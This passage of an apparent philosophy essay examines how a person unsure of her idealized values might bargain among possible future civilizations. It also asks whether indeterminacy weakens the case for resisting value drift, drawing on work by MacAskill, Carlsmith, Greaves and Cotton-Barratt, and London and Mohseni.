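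The other change is that Ines has no probabilities to set the exponents. Averaging also loses its weights without probabilities, so bargaining compares less badly with it here. She can leave out the exponents and treat the delegates equally, but that is still a decision about how much each endpoint counts.

### Dividing a civilization among P, Q and R

Suppose the charter can divide a civilization's worlds among P, Q and R, and each delegate values each future in proportion to its share of the worlds. If half the worlds go to P and half to Q, the pleasure delegate scores the result 55, halfway between 40 and 70.

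Suppose also that S happens if the delegates fail to agree, and that S scores 0 for pleasure, 0 for relationships and 20 for discovery. Giving every world to P produces gains of 40, 100 and 30, with a product of 120,000. Giving every world to Q produces gains of 70, 40 and 80, with a product of 224,000. Giving about 19% of worlds to P and 81% to Q produces the highest possible product, about 233,000. No worlds go to R, because R's worlds are nearly worthless to two of the delegates.

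Other assumptions about failure lead to different divisions:

| If the delegates fail to agree | P | Q | R | Scores for pleasure, relationships, discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S happens | 19% | 81% | 0% | 64, 51, 91 |
| Every delegate gets zero, as with an empty universe | 27% | 73% | 0% | 62, 56, 86 |
| One delegate, drawn at random, decides | 33% | 33% | 33% | 70, 50, 52 |
| Each delegate gets her lowest score among P, Q and R | 10% | 90% | 0% | 67, 46, 95 |
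| T (widespread suffering) happens | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70, 40, 100 |

The first two rows differ only in that the discovery delegate's fallback drops by 20 points. She then has more to lose if the talks fail, so she has to concede more worlds to P.

In the third row, the fallback is an even chance of P, Q or R, which each delegate values the same as giving each future a third of the worlds. No deal can improve on this for all the delegates. Weights of 48 for pleasure, 29 for relationships and 6 for discovery give P, Q and R the same total score of 5,120, so every division of worlds has that total too. A division that raised one delegate's score without lowering another's would have a higher total, so none exists. The delegates therefore have nothing to gain from an agreement, and the equal division stands.

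The same calculation shows that supervaluation can't rank any of these divisions against another. Bargaining chooses one, but the choice depends almost entirely on the disagreement point, which can even reverse the order of P and Q. If failed bargaining would leave a modest human settlement that scored 30 for relationships and zero on the other two, about 60% of worlds would go to P.

When a union bargains with a company, what happens if talks fail is mostly a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for moral theories, because "bargaining" between them is only a metaphor. They consider giving each theory the score of its worst option, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or using something outside the bargaining, such as doing nothing, and find no compelling reason to prefer one. The same is true of Ines's endpoints. If each delegate's worst option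 is used, the result also depends on which options count. With only P, Q and R, 10% of worlds go to P, but adding T, which no delegate would choose, reduces that to none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting an option only if no other option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest, which would exclude T.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different fallback, a marketplace in which each theory's delegate controls a share of the person's resources equal to the theory's probability and can spend it freely. If Ines gave each delegate a third of the worlds, the result would again be equal thirds. In other cases the delegates would do better to trade. In one of their examples, Jane is evenly torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If each delegate spent half of her money, one half would pay for fertility treatment and the other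 for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the delegates would agree to spend all the money on nets.

This proposal is attractive because no delegate can end up worse off than if she had used her own share. But ownership is as much an assumption as the other fallbacks. It implies that Ines should devote a third of all worlds to uniform bliss, which two of her three delegates consider almost worthless.

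### Parties, weights and rules

Someone also has to decide which endpoints get a delegate. Under supervaluation, admitting the endpoint at which Ines loves suffering only removed verdicts, but under bargaining it can give that endpoint part of the universe. Suppose this fourth delegate has the same scores as before (100 for T, 10 for P, 5 for Q and 0 for R). If each delegate owns a quarter of the worlds, the fourth can get 28.75 points without a deal. It would therefore reject any agreement in which less than 21% of worlds contained widespread suffering, even if all the others went to P.

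Weights have a similar problem. Suppose Ines again splits the pleasure endpoint into intense joy and calm contentment, with the same scores for both. If S happens when bargaining fails and each delegate has equal weight, P's share falls from 19% to about 1%. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, splitting one theory into two identical theories doesn't change the outcome, because the theory's probability is split too. Ines could likewise give each half of the pleasure endpoint half a vote, but she would first have to know that they were halves of one endpoint rather than separate endpoints.

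The result also depends on the exact scores. If the discovery delegate gave P 90 points instead of 50, her ranking of the futures would stay the same, but with S as the fallback, P's share would rise from 19% to about 68%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that not everyone accepts Nash's fourth condition. A party whose best possible outcome is ruled out may lower her expectations and settle for less, even if she would never have got that outcome. Replacing the condition with a different one leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of her largest possible gain. With an empty universe as the fallback, each of Ines's delegates has a largest possible gain of 100 points, so this solution gives them equal scores. P gets 45% of worlds, Q gets 39% and R gets the rest, which gives every delegate about 62 points. If Ines instead rescales each delegate's scores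 for P, Q and R to run from 0 to 1 and averages them with equal weights, Q has the highest average and gets everything.

She must also decide how much to include in one negotiation. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Jenny gives equal credence to two moral theories. The first puts great weight on preventing extinction and slightly favors killing one person. The second puts great weight on not killing and slightly favors helping the homeless. If she bargains over the two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, each choice follows the theory that gives it more weight, so she kills no one and gives the money to work on preventing extinction. This outcome scores 9 out of 10 on both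 theories.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should include whatever plans she can decide on now, and Jenny can easily decide on both matters together. This seems sensible for Jenny, but its implications for Ines are less clear. Ines could decide today how to divide the worlds, but not everything the inhabitants will do for a million years.

### Whether the delegates could agree on a procedure

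These choices might seem to leave Ines with her original problem, because choosing a procedure for the negotiation raises the same circularity as choosing a procedure for idealizing her. The delegates would not agree on a procedure, because each can see what outcome it would produce. The relationships delegate would choose an empty universe as the disagreement point, which gets her 56 points. The discovery delegate would prefer T, which gets her 100. They could bargain about the procedure, but they would need a disagreement point for that negotiation too.

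In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith grants that averaging, voting and negotiating among possible selves all raise worries about circularity and further indeterminacy, but replies that some procedures are still worse than others because every party would reject them. The delegates could reject any procedure that led to S or T, or that made Jane's fertility and contraception spending cancel out. They would also reject a future that scored 60 at every endpoint if they could have the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, which gives each about 62.

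However, this reply can't select one of the divisions in the table. Each division is better for some delegate than any of the others, except that the pleasure delegate is indifferent between two of them, so the delegates would never unanimously prefer a procedure that produces one division to a procedure that produces another. Bargaining helps Ines avoid waste, but most of what else it adds to supervaluation comes from her own decisions about fallbacks and weights. She might still find it useful, since she may be willing to adopt the principle "Divide the worlds fairly between the things I might come to care about," as long as she recognizes that she is adopting it.

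### What trade can gain

How much bargaining can achieve depends largely on whether the parties want different things or compete for the same thing. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people would be content with a pleasant, recognizably human society, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly the best future by its own standards, even if the minority began with very little power. Groups might also trade because they care about different places or kinds of star system, or because they differ in patience or attitudes to risk. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar deal between people who want the future to stay human and people who want worthy successors.

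Ines's delegates can't make such a deal, because each of them values every additional world as much as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little from trade in that situation, except through *hybrid goods*, which are uses of resources that serve several values at once. For instance, people who want bliss and people who want wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

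A good enough hybrid would solve most of Ines's problem. Suppose a hybrid future scored 80 at every endpoint. Each delegate would prefer it to an equal division of P, Q and R, and Nash's rule would assign every world to it under all five fallbacks in the table. The disagreement point matters so much in the original example because one delegate can gain worlds only if another loses them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that hybrids this good will be common, since the best way to produce one kind of value is probably very specific. Having similar values can even make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, nothing they could do together would satisfy both, whereas either of them might make a good deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

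The same bargaining rule could also produce quite different futures depending on when people bargain. People who bargained now might get most of what they want from a modest supply of ordinary goods, so they would give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they were very rich, their remaining wishes might be for things that every extra galaxy would give them more of, and they would be much harder to satisfy.

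### Threats

Bargaining can also make the world worse. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

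Threats could do great harm if people carry them out. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that 1% of all resources go into making things as bad as possible for somebody. This reduces the value of the future by only two percentage points if good and bad count equally, but it makes the whole future worse than nothing if bad things count a hundred times as much. They think preventing such threats is worth a good deal of effort, but they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

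The table of fallbacks shows how a threat could work among Ines's delegates. When the fallback is T instead of S, the discovery delegate's score rises from 91 to 100 and the pleasure delegate's from 64 to 70, while the relationships delegate's falls from 51 to 40. The discovery and pleasure delegates would therefore benefit from a credible threat to bring about T, even though all three delegates rank it last.

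Ines can disallow this. Her delegates are imaginary and cannot carry out threats, so she can choose a fallback that none of them could have worsened on purpose. Real factions in a far future would have armies or factories, and changing an assumption would not remove their power to threaten.

### Goods that must be everywhere or nowhere

Dividing worlds between delegates works only if each delegate values getting part of what she wants. Suppose one of Ines's endpoints favors digital minds designed to enjoy serving others, while at the other, a single world of such servants would ruin the future. The second endpoint's delegate would gain nothing from controlling half the worlds. She needs a ban everywhere, which would leave the other delegate with nothing.

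Some indivisible choices allow a compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. A person is evenly torn between a view that counts every animal equally and one on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while dividing the bricks between the shafts drowns them all. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block has an expected worth of 15 and 7.5, so blocking neither is better than the coin toss on both views.

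The two delegates who disagree about servants have no such middle option. They could toss a coin between a ban and a civilization of servants, and each would prefer an even chance to certain defeat. Kaczmarek and two colleagues discuss settling such cases by lottery, with each theory's chance of winning equal to the person's confidence in it. In their example, someone has 10% confidence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a trolley and 90% in one that forbids it, so the lottery would result in a push one time in ten. One of the three finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

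They also offer a version without chance, in which the person takes the option that would be most likely to win the lottery and may choose freely if there is a tie. Under this version, the man stays off the tracks. But Ines has one delegate on each side and no reason to weight them unequally, so the lottery is tied and she may choose either the ban or the servants. She could already have concluded this because neither is better at both endpoints.

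## Whether indeterminacy weakens the case for resisting value drift

Bargaining gives Ines a compromise only after she decides what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and no other method has shown whether P (preserved human flourishing) is better than Q (joyful alien descendants). This is awkward for people who want to prevent value drift, because they usually argue that a future run by descendants with very different values would be worse. If "worse" means worse by our idealized values, and there is no fact about whether those values favour P or Q, then a civilization that set out for P and ended at Q has lost nothing that Ines can identify. Resisting the change would still have had downsides, and it might have required a very powerful government.

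### The case for letting values drift

Some people go further and welcome drift, partly because of how people acquire their values. A woman might give away a tenth of her income because of the friends she had at twenty. If she has other friends at forty and stops giving, the same sort of process that gave her the value has taken it away, and it isn't obvious why the earlier friends should have more authority than the later ones. On this view, resistance to drift is mostly attachment to present values and fear of change. Most people would object if racists arranged their children's lives so that the children never encountered a reason to reconsider racism, and a defender of drift can ask why admirable people should do the same with their own values.

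Another argument is that value drift is a kind of learning. Hardly anyone would want to have kept the values they held at six, and later values usually reflect more experience and thought. A civilization's values might mature in the same way.

TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes the hope of Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, for a "worthy successor" to humanity. In a podcast series that includes The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, he looks for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He is not defending whatever drift happens to produce, since a successor might be unworthy. The subtitle of The Trajectory's *Scott Aaronson* describes a middle position, in which AI "evolves our values without replacing them".

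The argument about origins applies to every value, because all values have causes that could have been different, including the dislike of racism and the wish to let other people change their minds. If that were a reason to stop protecting a value, nobody would have reason to protect any. A defender of drift can reply that people should be free to change, but drift might also remove people's commitment to freedom.

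Indeterminacy also counts against the claim that drift is progress. If there is no fact about whether P or Q is better, Ines can't call the change an improvement or a loss. The comparison with growing up may hold when people change their values after thinking about them. It doesn't hold when one group's values spread because the group gathered resources 0.1% faster per century, since nobody in either group learned anything. Faggella's worthy successors also need a standard of worth. To be determinately better than P, a successor civilization would have to score above 40 for pleasure, 100 for relationships and 50 for discovery, and Q's score for relationships is too low.

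### What unresisted drift might lead to

The challenge compares P with Q, but a civilization that lets its values drift doesn't get to choose Q. It might end at S, where competing replicators have no experience, or at T, where suffering is widespread. At each of her three endpoints, Ines judges both to be worse than P or Q. The table shows the expected scores for two invented estimates of where drift leads.

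| | Pleasure | Human relationships | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Drift with 50% Q, 30% S, 20% T | 15 | 4 | 46 |
| Drift with 70% Q, 20% S, 10% T | 39 | 20 | 69 |

On the first estimate, P is better at every endpoint, so keeping the civilization on course for P is determinately better than letting it drift. Ines can say this without knowing how P compares with Q. On the second estimate, drift is better at the discovery endpoint and worse at the other two, so neither option is determinately better. Like bargaining, the calculation uses the sizes of the scores at each endpoint, but it does not compare scores across endpoints.

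How likely do the condemned futures have to be? Discovery is the endpoint most favourable to drift, so it sets the limit:

| If drift doesn't lead to Q, it leads to | Chance of missing Q above which resisting is determinately better |
|---|---|
| Always T | 33% |
| T or S, equally often | 43% |
| Always S | 63% |

Nobody has good estimates of these chances, and Bostrom didn't predict which way selection would go. Someone who accepts any chance between 20% and 60% would have no verdict if the alternative to Q were an even mixture of S and T.

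The verdict on the first estimate is also fragile, because P leads by 25 points for pleasure and 96 for relationships but by only 4 for discovery. If resistance used up resources worth 5 points at every endpoint, drift would be better for discovery and the verdict would no longer hold. A low chance of success has a smaller effect. If resistance worked only half the time and the civilization otherwise drifted, P's leads would halve but none would reverse, so resisting would still be determinately better if it used no resources.

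Resistance also carries its own risk, because a government strong enough to stop values from changing for a million years could come under the control of someone cruel. Suppose resistance leads to P nine times in ten and to T otherwise. It then scores 26, 82 and 40, and its 40 for discovery is below drift's 46. The verdict fails whenever the chance of T is above 4%.

### Guarding only against condemned futures

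Ines might therefore stop trying to keep the civilization human and guard only against S and T. Suppose she could turn the civilization back to P whenever it was about to reach one of them, and otherwise let it drift. On the first estimate, it would then have an even chance of reaching P or Q, for scores of 55, 70 and 75, each higher than the score for unresisted drift at the same endpoint. The policy also beats unresisted drift on the second estimate, and on any other that includes some chance of S or T, because it only ever replaces S or T with P, which is better at every endpoint. She would need to estimate the probabilities only to judge whether the policy is worth the effort.

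It is hard to know when to act. In Bostrom's story about minds that rent modules, no single change does much obvious harm, yet at the end nobody is conscious. A guard who waits for S might find nobody left to appeal to, but one who acts early will sometimes stop a civilization that was on its way to Q. Ines could watch for signs, such as minds that give up their own experiences displacing the others, but she would need to recognize them in creatures she doesn't understand.

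Guarding against the worst futures may not be enough. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue against the assumption that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. They think people can also affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, similarly distinguishes preventing futures of roughly zero value from improving the futures in which humanity survives.

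Ines can accept much of this. If a joyful alien future could score 70, 40 and 100 points at her three endpoints, or 20 fewer at each, she has a clear reason to prefer the first, though neither future is condemned. So she should resist any change that makes a future worse at every endpoint, not only changes that end in S or T. But as long as her idealized values settle what is good, she can't accept that P and Q must differ greatly in value by some measure that her endpoints have missed. If she gives some credence to moral realism, though, one of them may really be much better, and she has an ordinary reason to try to find out which.

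### Keeping reflection possible

Finding out whether our idealized values are determinate takes time, and the long-term future could be fixed before we do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events in the next few decades could set its course. He grants that history has been in constant flux so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values exactly, and could not build institutions that reliably kept to their aims. New technology could remove all three limits.

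Suppose one government dominated the world and had AI as capable as people in every domain. It could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, put the police and army under that system, store copies of it in many places, and regularly check later versions against the original for changes. People might also stop dying, or design children who shared their views. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

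A government doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their power for only 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. Ten such stages would last 10,230 years. If the rulers had a 5% chance of losing power at each stage, they would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk instead halved at each stage because their methods kept improving, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. MacAskill calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity".

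Anyone determined to preserve P would want these tools. MacAskill recognizes the temptation to lock in one's values, and says that refusing might even seem "morally reckless", since a fascist regime could take over later. But a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. He also worries that permanence would remove the change that comes with new generations. Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones accept better views, and moral progress may work similarly. If each generation designs the next to agree with it, that source of change disappears.

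A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that no culture could stay the same across distant star systems, because signals can't travel faster than light and the systems couldn't communicate often enough to keep from diverging. This seems right about cultures like ours, but settlers who each carried a copy of the same enforcing system, with the original to check it against, wouldn't need much contact. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first might hold them indefinitely.

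MacAskill proposes that society aim for a *viatopia* instead of choosing a final state now. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term for a halfway stage that puts society on course for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open. Likewise, people can want abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, whatever future they eventually aim for. MacAskill also wants many different futures to remain possible, people to become better at reflecting on their values, and better arguments to win out over time in debate.

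Indeterminacy does little to weaken the first list. Knowledge and peace would raise the scores of P, Q and R at most endpoints Ines can imagine, so a society that has them is determinately better placed than one that doesn't. The second list is less secure. MacAskill expects that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to our "more-enlightened descendants". If careful reflection could as easily lead to admiration for P, Q or R (uniform bliss), descendants who had reflected for a thousand years would be better informed than we are, but there might be no single direction in which they were more enlightened. It might also be unclear which arguments were better. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's point that failed predictions correct false beliefs but not aims, and suggests that ethical reflection is largely "a free for all" if there are no moral facts.

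To see what Ines gains by waiting, suppose she can either commit to P today or let people reflect and then choose whatever seems best to them. Suppose also that reflection is equally likely to lead them to each of her three endpoints. They would choose R at the pleasure endpoint, P at the relationships endpoint and Q at the discovery endpoint.

| | Pleasure | Human relationships | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
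| Commit to P now | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Reflect, then choose | 70 | 50 | 52 |

Scoring each outcome by the values people would hold at the time would give reflection 100 every time and make it look far better than committing now, but it would also reward any change of values, including brainwashing, as long as people got what they had come to want. Judged by any one endpoint, reflection gives only a one-in-three chance of the best future, and Ines has no verdict between waiting and P.

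Waiting does better when compared with drift. On the first estimate, it scores higher than unresisted drift at every endpoint. On the second, drift still scores higher for discovery, by 69 to 52. So the reason to keep reflection open is partly the same as the reason to guard against S and T. A society still thinking about its values is less likely to slide into something that all of Ines's endpoints condemn.

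A society also has to keep reflection open by some means. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of deciding that left room for experiment, rather than a particular outcome. Fixing a procedure is still a kind of permanence, though a much milder one. When the nine copies of Ines ranked three futures, each of three voting rules produced a different winner, so whoever writes the rules could decide the outcome without meaning to. Letting later generations amend the rules would help, but it would also let them abolish reflection. Leaving values free to change for a long time also gives selection more time to act on them, unless the society limits the advantages of growing faster.

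### A theorem about reflecting before acting

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a result that seems to give a more general reason for reflection. Suppose Ines values supporting her language at 50. If she thought about it more, she would see two ways to do it: recording the last speakers or keeping a village school open. She expects one to be worth 70 and the other 30, but she can't yet say which. If she gave money now, she could expect 50. If she reflected first, she would choose the better one and get 70.

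The general argument is short. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will assign to the two versions, and let *p* be the probability that an unreflective choice would turn out to be the first. Then

max(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≥ *p* × *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *u*₂,

because the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them. If *p* is neither 0 nor 1, the two sides are equal only when *u*₁ = *u*₂. If she is uncertain enough that an exact tie has no chance of happening, reflection has a positive expected value.

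London and Mohseni need several assumptions to prove this:

- Ines can rank every pair of options, however finely she describes them.
- Her present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflection. They call this the *Refinement Reflection Principle*.
- She is genuinely unsure what reflection will show.
- Reflection costs nothing. If each round has a fixed cost and brings less than the one before, she should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs.

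They also treat her present view as a coarse version of a complete valuation that a thinker with no limits would already have settled. They set aside "transformative" experiences, which change what a person cares about. In their model, the gain comes from specifying her existing commitments more exactly.

Ines's situation breaks the first two assumptions where her endpoints diverge. She has no ranking of P and Q, and her present valuation of P can't equal the average of 40, 100 and 50, because numbers on different scales have no meaningful average. More basically, there is no complete valuation behind her present view for reflection to reveal. When reflection takes her to the discovery endpoint, it settles something that was open rather than giving her a more detailed picture of what she already valued. The theorem therefore doesn't show that she gains by reaching an endpoint, and it gives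 no reason to think that a civilization gains by reflecting until its members agree on one.

It does support a more limited kind of reflection. London and Mohseni extend the model to a person with two values that she can't weigh against each other, and show that looking more closely at her options can reveal one that is at least as good as the others by both values and better by one of them. She can then choose it without weighing the values. This isn't guaranteed, but it has a positive probability provided that she doesn't rule it out from the start.

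Ines can treat her endpoints in the same way. Suppose she is heading for P, and closer study reveals a way to organize human life that scores 50, 105 and 60. She should change course, whichever endpoint she cares about most. If she changes course only for an improvement at every endpoint, searching can't lead her to a future that is worse at any of them, except through the time and resources the search uses. This is a good argument for keeping inquiry into options open, but a weaker one for keeping people's ultimate aims open.

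The model also applies to bargaining. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that whatever one gains, the other must lose. After reflection they see that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under Nash's rule, both parties can expect to do strictly better when they discover that what they are dividing has two parts, which they may value differently. Ines's delegates might likewise discover parts of a world that they value differently. But the proof assumes that the parties can allocate the parts separately, and delegates can't easily divide a world so that one gets its pleasure and another gets its friendships.

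### Resisting on the strength of present attitudes

Ines might deny the assumption made so far, that she needs her idealized values to justify resistance. She loves friendship, music and jokes now, and she would be sorry if they disappeared. If asked why those attitudes should count when she might have had others, she can answer that they are the ones she has. The defender of drift has no neutral standard for calling this a mistake, since any standard would rest on some other value, which Ines may not share.

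This reply fits well with the rule that a choice is permissible unless another option is better at every endpoint. Voting for P doesn't go against any determinate verdict, so Ines may vote for it, and her present love of human life gives her a reason to do so. The reply doesn't show that anybody else ought to resist, since someone whose present attitudes favour the joyful aliens may vote for Q on the same grounds.

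One difficulty with relying on present attitudes is that they include mistakes, which is why people appealed to idealized values in the first place. A slaveholder in 1800 could have cited his present attitudes to justify resisting abolition. Ines can reduce this problem by correcting the errors that every idealization would correct, such as Alfred's belief that his robot puppy is conscious, and relying on her present attitudes only where idealizations diverge. This compromise is sensible, but it means that her present attitudes don't have authority entirely on their own.

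Present attitudes may also give little guidance about very strange futures. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral outlooks to train lines that share a track for several stations and then separate. Stealing from the poor is bad on nearly every outlook, because people formed their outlooks partly to fit such cases, but the outlooks differ sharply on what to do with a galaxy. Ines formed her love of jokes among people who tell them. That love may leave her with a strong feeling about losing jokes but no idea how much pleasure or discovery would make up for the loss.

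The most serious difficulty is Carlsmith's point about small differences in values. If they are enough for Ines to resist her descendants, they are also enough for her to distrust her later self. This is less pressing for someone who doesn't think that small differences lead to worthless futures. Ines can also care about how she changes. She may be content for a friend's argument to change her mind but unwilling to let a drug do it, and she may want the same for her descendants. Given her present attitudes, she would then oppose drift through selection but accept drift through discussion, even if both would end at Q.

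However, the attitude has to be strong enough to justify what resistance does to others. Ines's descendants will have present attitudes too, and they may include nearly everyone who ever lives. If she designs them to love what she loves, they won't object, but only because she designed them that way. If she doesn't, they may prefer Q and resent the institutions that hold them to P.

### Choosing values instead of discovering them

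Carlsmith responds to indeterminacy by changing what he expects reflection to do. *On the limits of idealized values* borrows a distinction between passive and active ethics from a paper by Chang. A *passive* agent treats the right values as something to detect and obey, as realists do with moral facts and many subjectivists do with their idealized selves. An *active* agent recognizes that some choices create the standard that they would otherwise have to meet.

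Carlsmith illustrates the trouble with purely passive agents with the view that you should do whatever you would do with full information. Suppose you get full information and ask what to do. You should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation, but what you would do is try to do what you should, which is again whatever you would do. You can escape the circle by simply choosing, and on this view your choice will be right. But you can't learn from the view that choosing is what remains for you to do. Other versions of the view avoid the circle, for example by appealing to desires, which arise without anyone choosing them. He thinks the case still shows that any agent who only ever tries to conform is missing something.

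He also considers the hope that a person's present self already determines the answer. That may be nearly true for some people, but he thinks everyone else has choices to make throughout reflection, not just once all the facts are in. Even someone whose idealizations all converged could decide to reject the result.

On this view, Ines could resist drift towards Q because she chooses to make human life one of the things she stands for. Drift then threatens her chance, and other people's, to make such choices. People who chose Q after long discussion would have made it theirs, but nobody has decided on Q if selection carries a civilization there. This would give her a reason to resist selection that doesn't require P to be better than Q.

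But the scores are the same however Q comes about. Losing authorship counts as a loss only if Ines values authorship, and at the endpoint where only pleasure matters she doesn't. So the loss isn't determinate either, unless choosing matters independently of idealized values. Carlsmith's view implies that it does, but he says only that he finds the view more compelling than passive versions of subjectivism and hasn't fully worked it out.

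The obvious objection is that such a choice is arbitrary. If no standard favours P, choosing it might be no better than picking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer, but he points out that someone picking a tin is indifferent between the two, while someone making a creative choice isn't. Ines isn't indifferent between P and Q, since she can name what she would miss in each. She would therefore have reasons for her choice, though they wouldn't require it. Williams's idea of making up one's mind about an indeterminate question is similar and open to the same objection.

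A civilization also can't choose its values the way a person does, because millions of people might create different ideals while competition determined which ones spread. To choose together, they would need a common way of deciding and some control over the advantage that faster growth brings, and both require resisting at least the drift that comes from selection. People would have to agree to resist that drift before they agreed on which values to choose. That may be possible, because someone who wants P and someone who wants Q can both object to letting the fastest-growing group decide. Hanson's warning that this would take a strong government over the whole civilization still applies, and such a government might keep the choice for itself.
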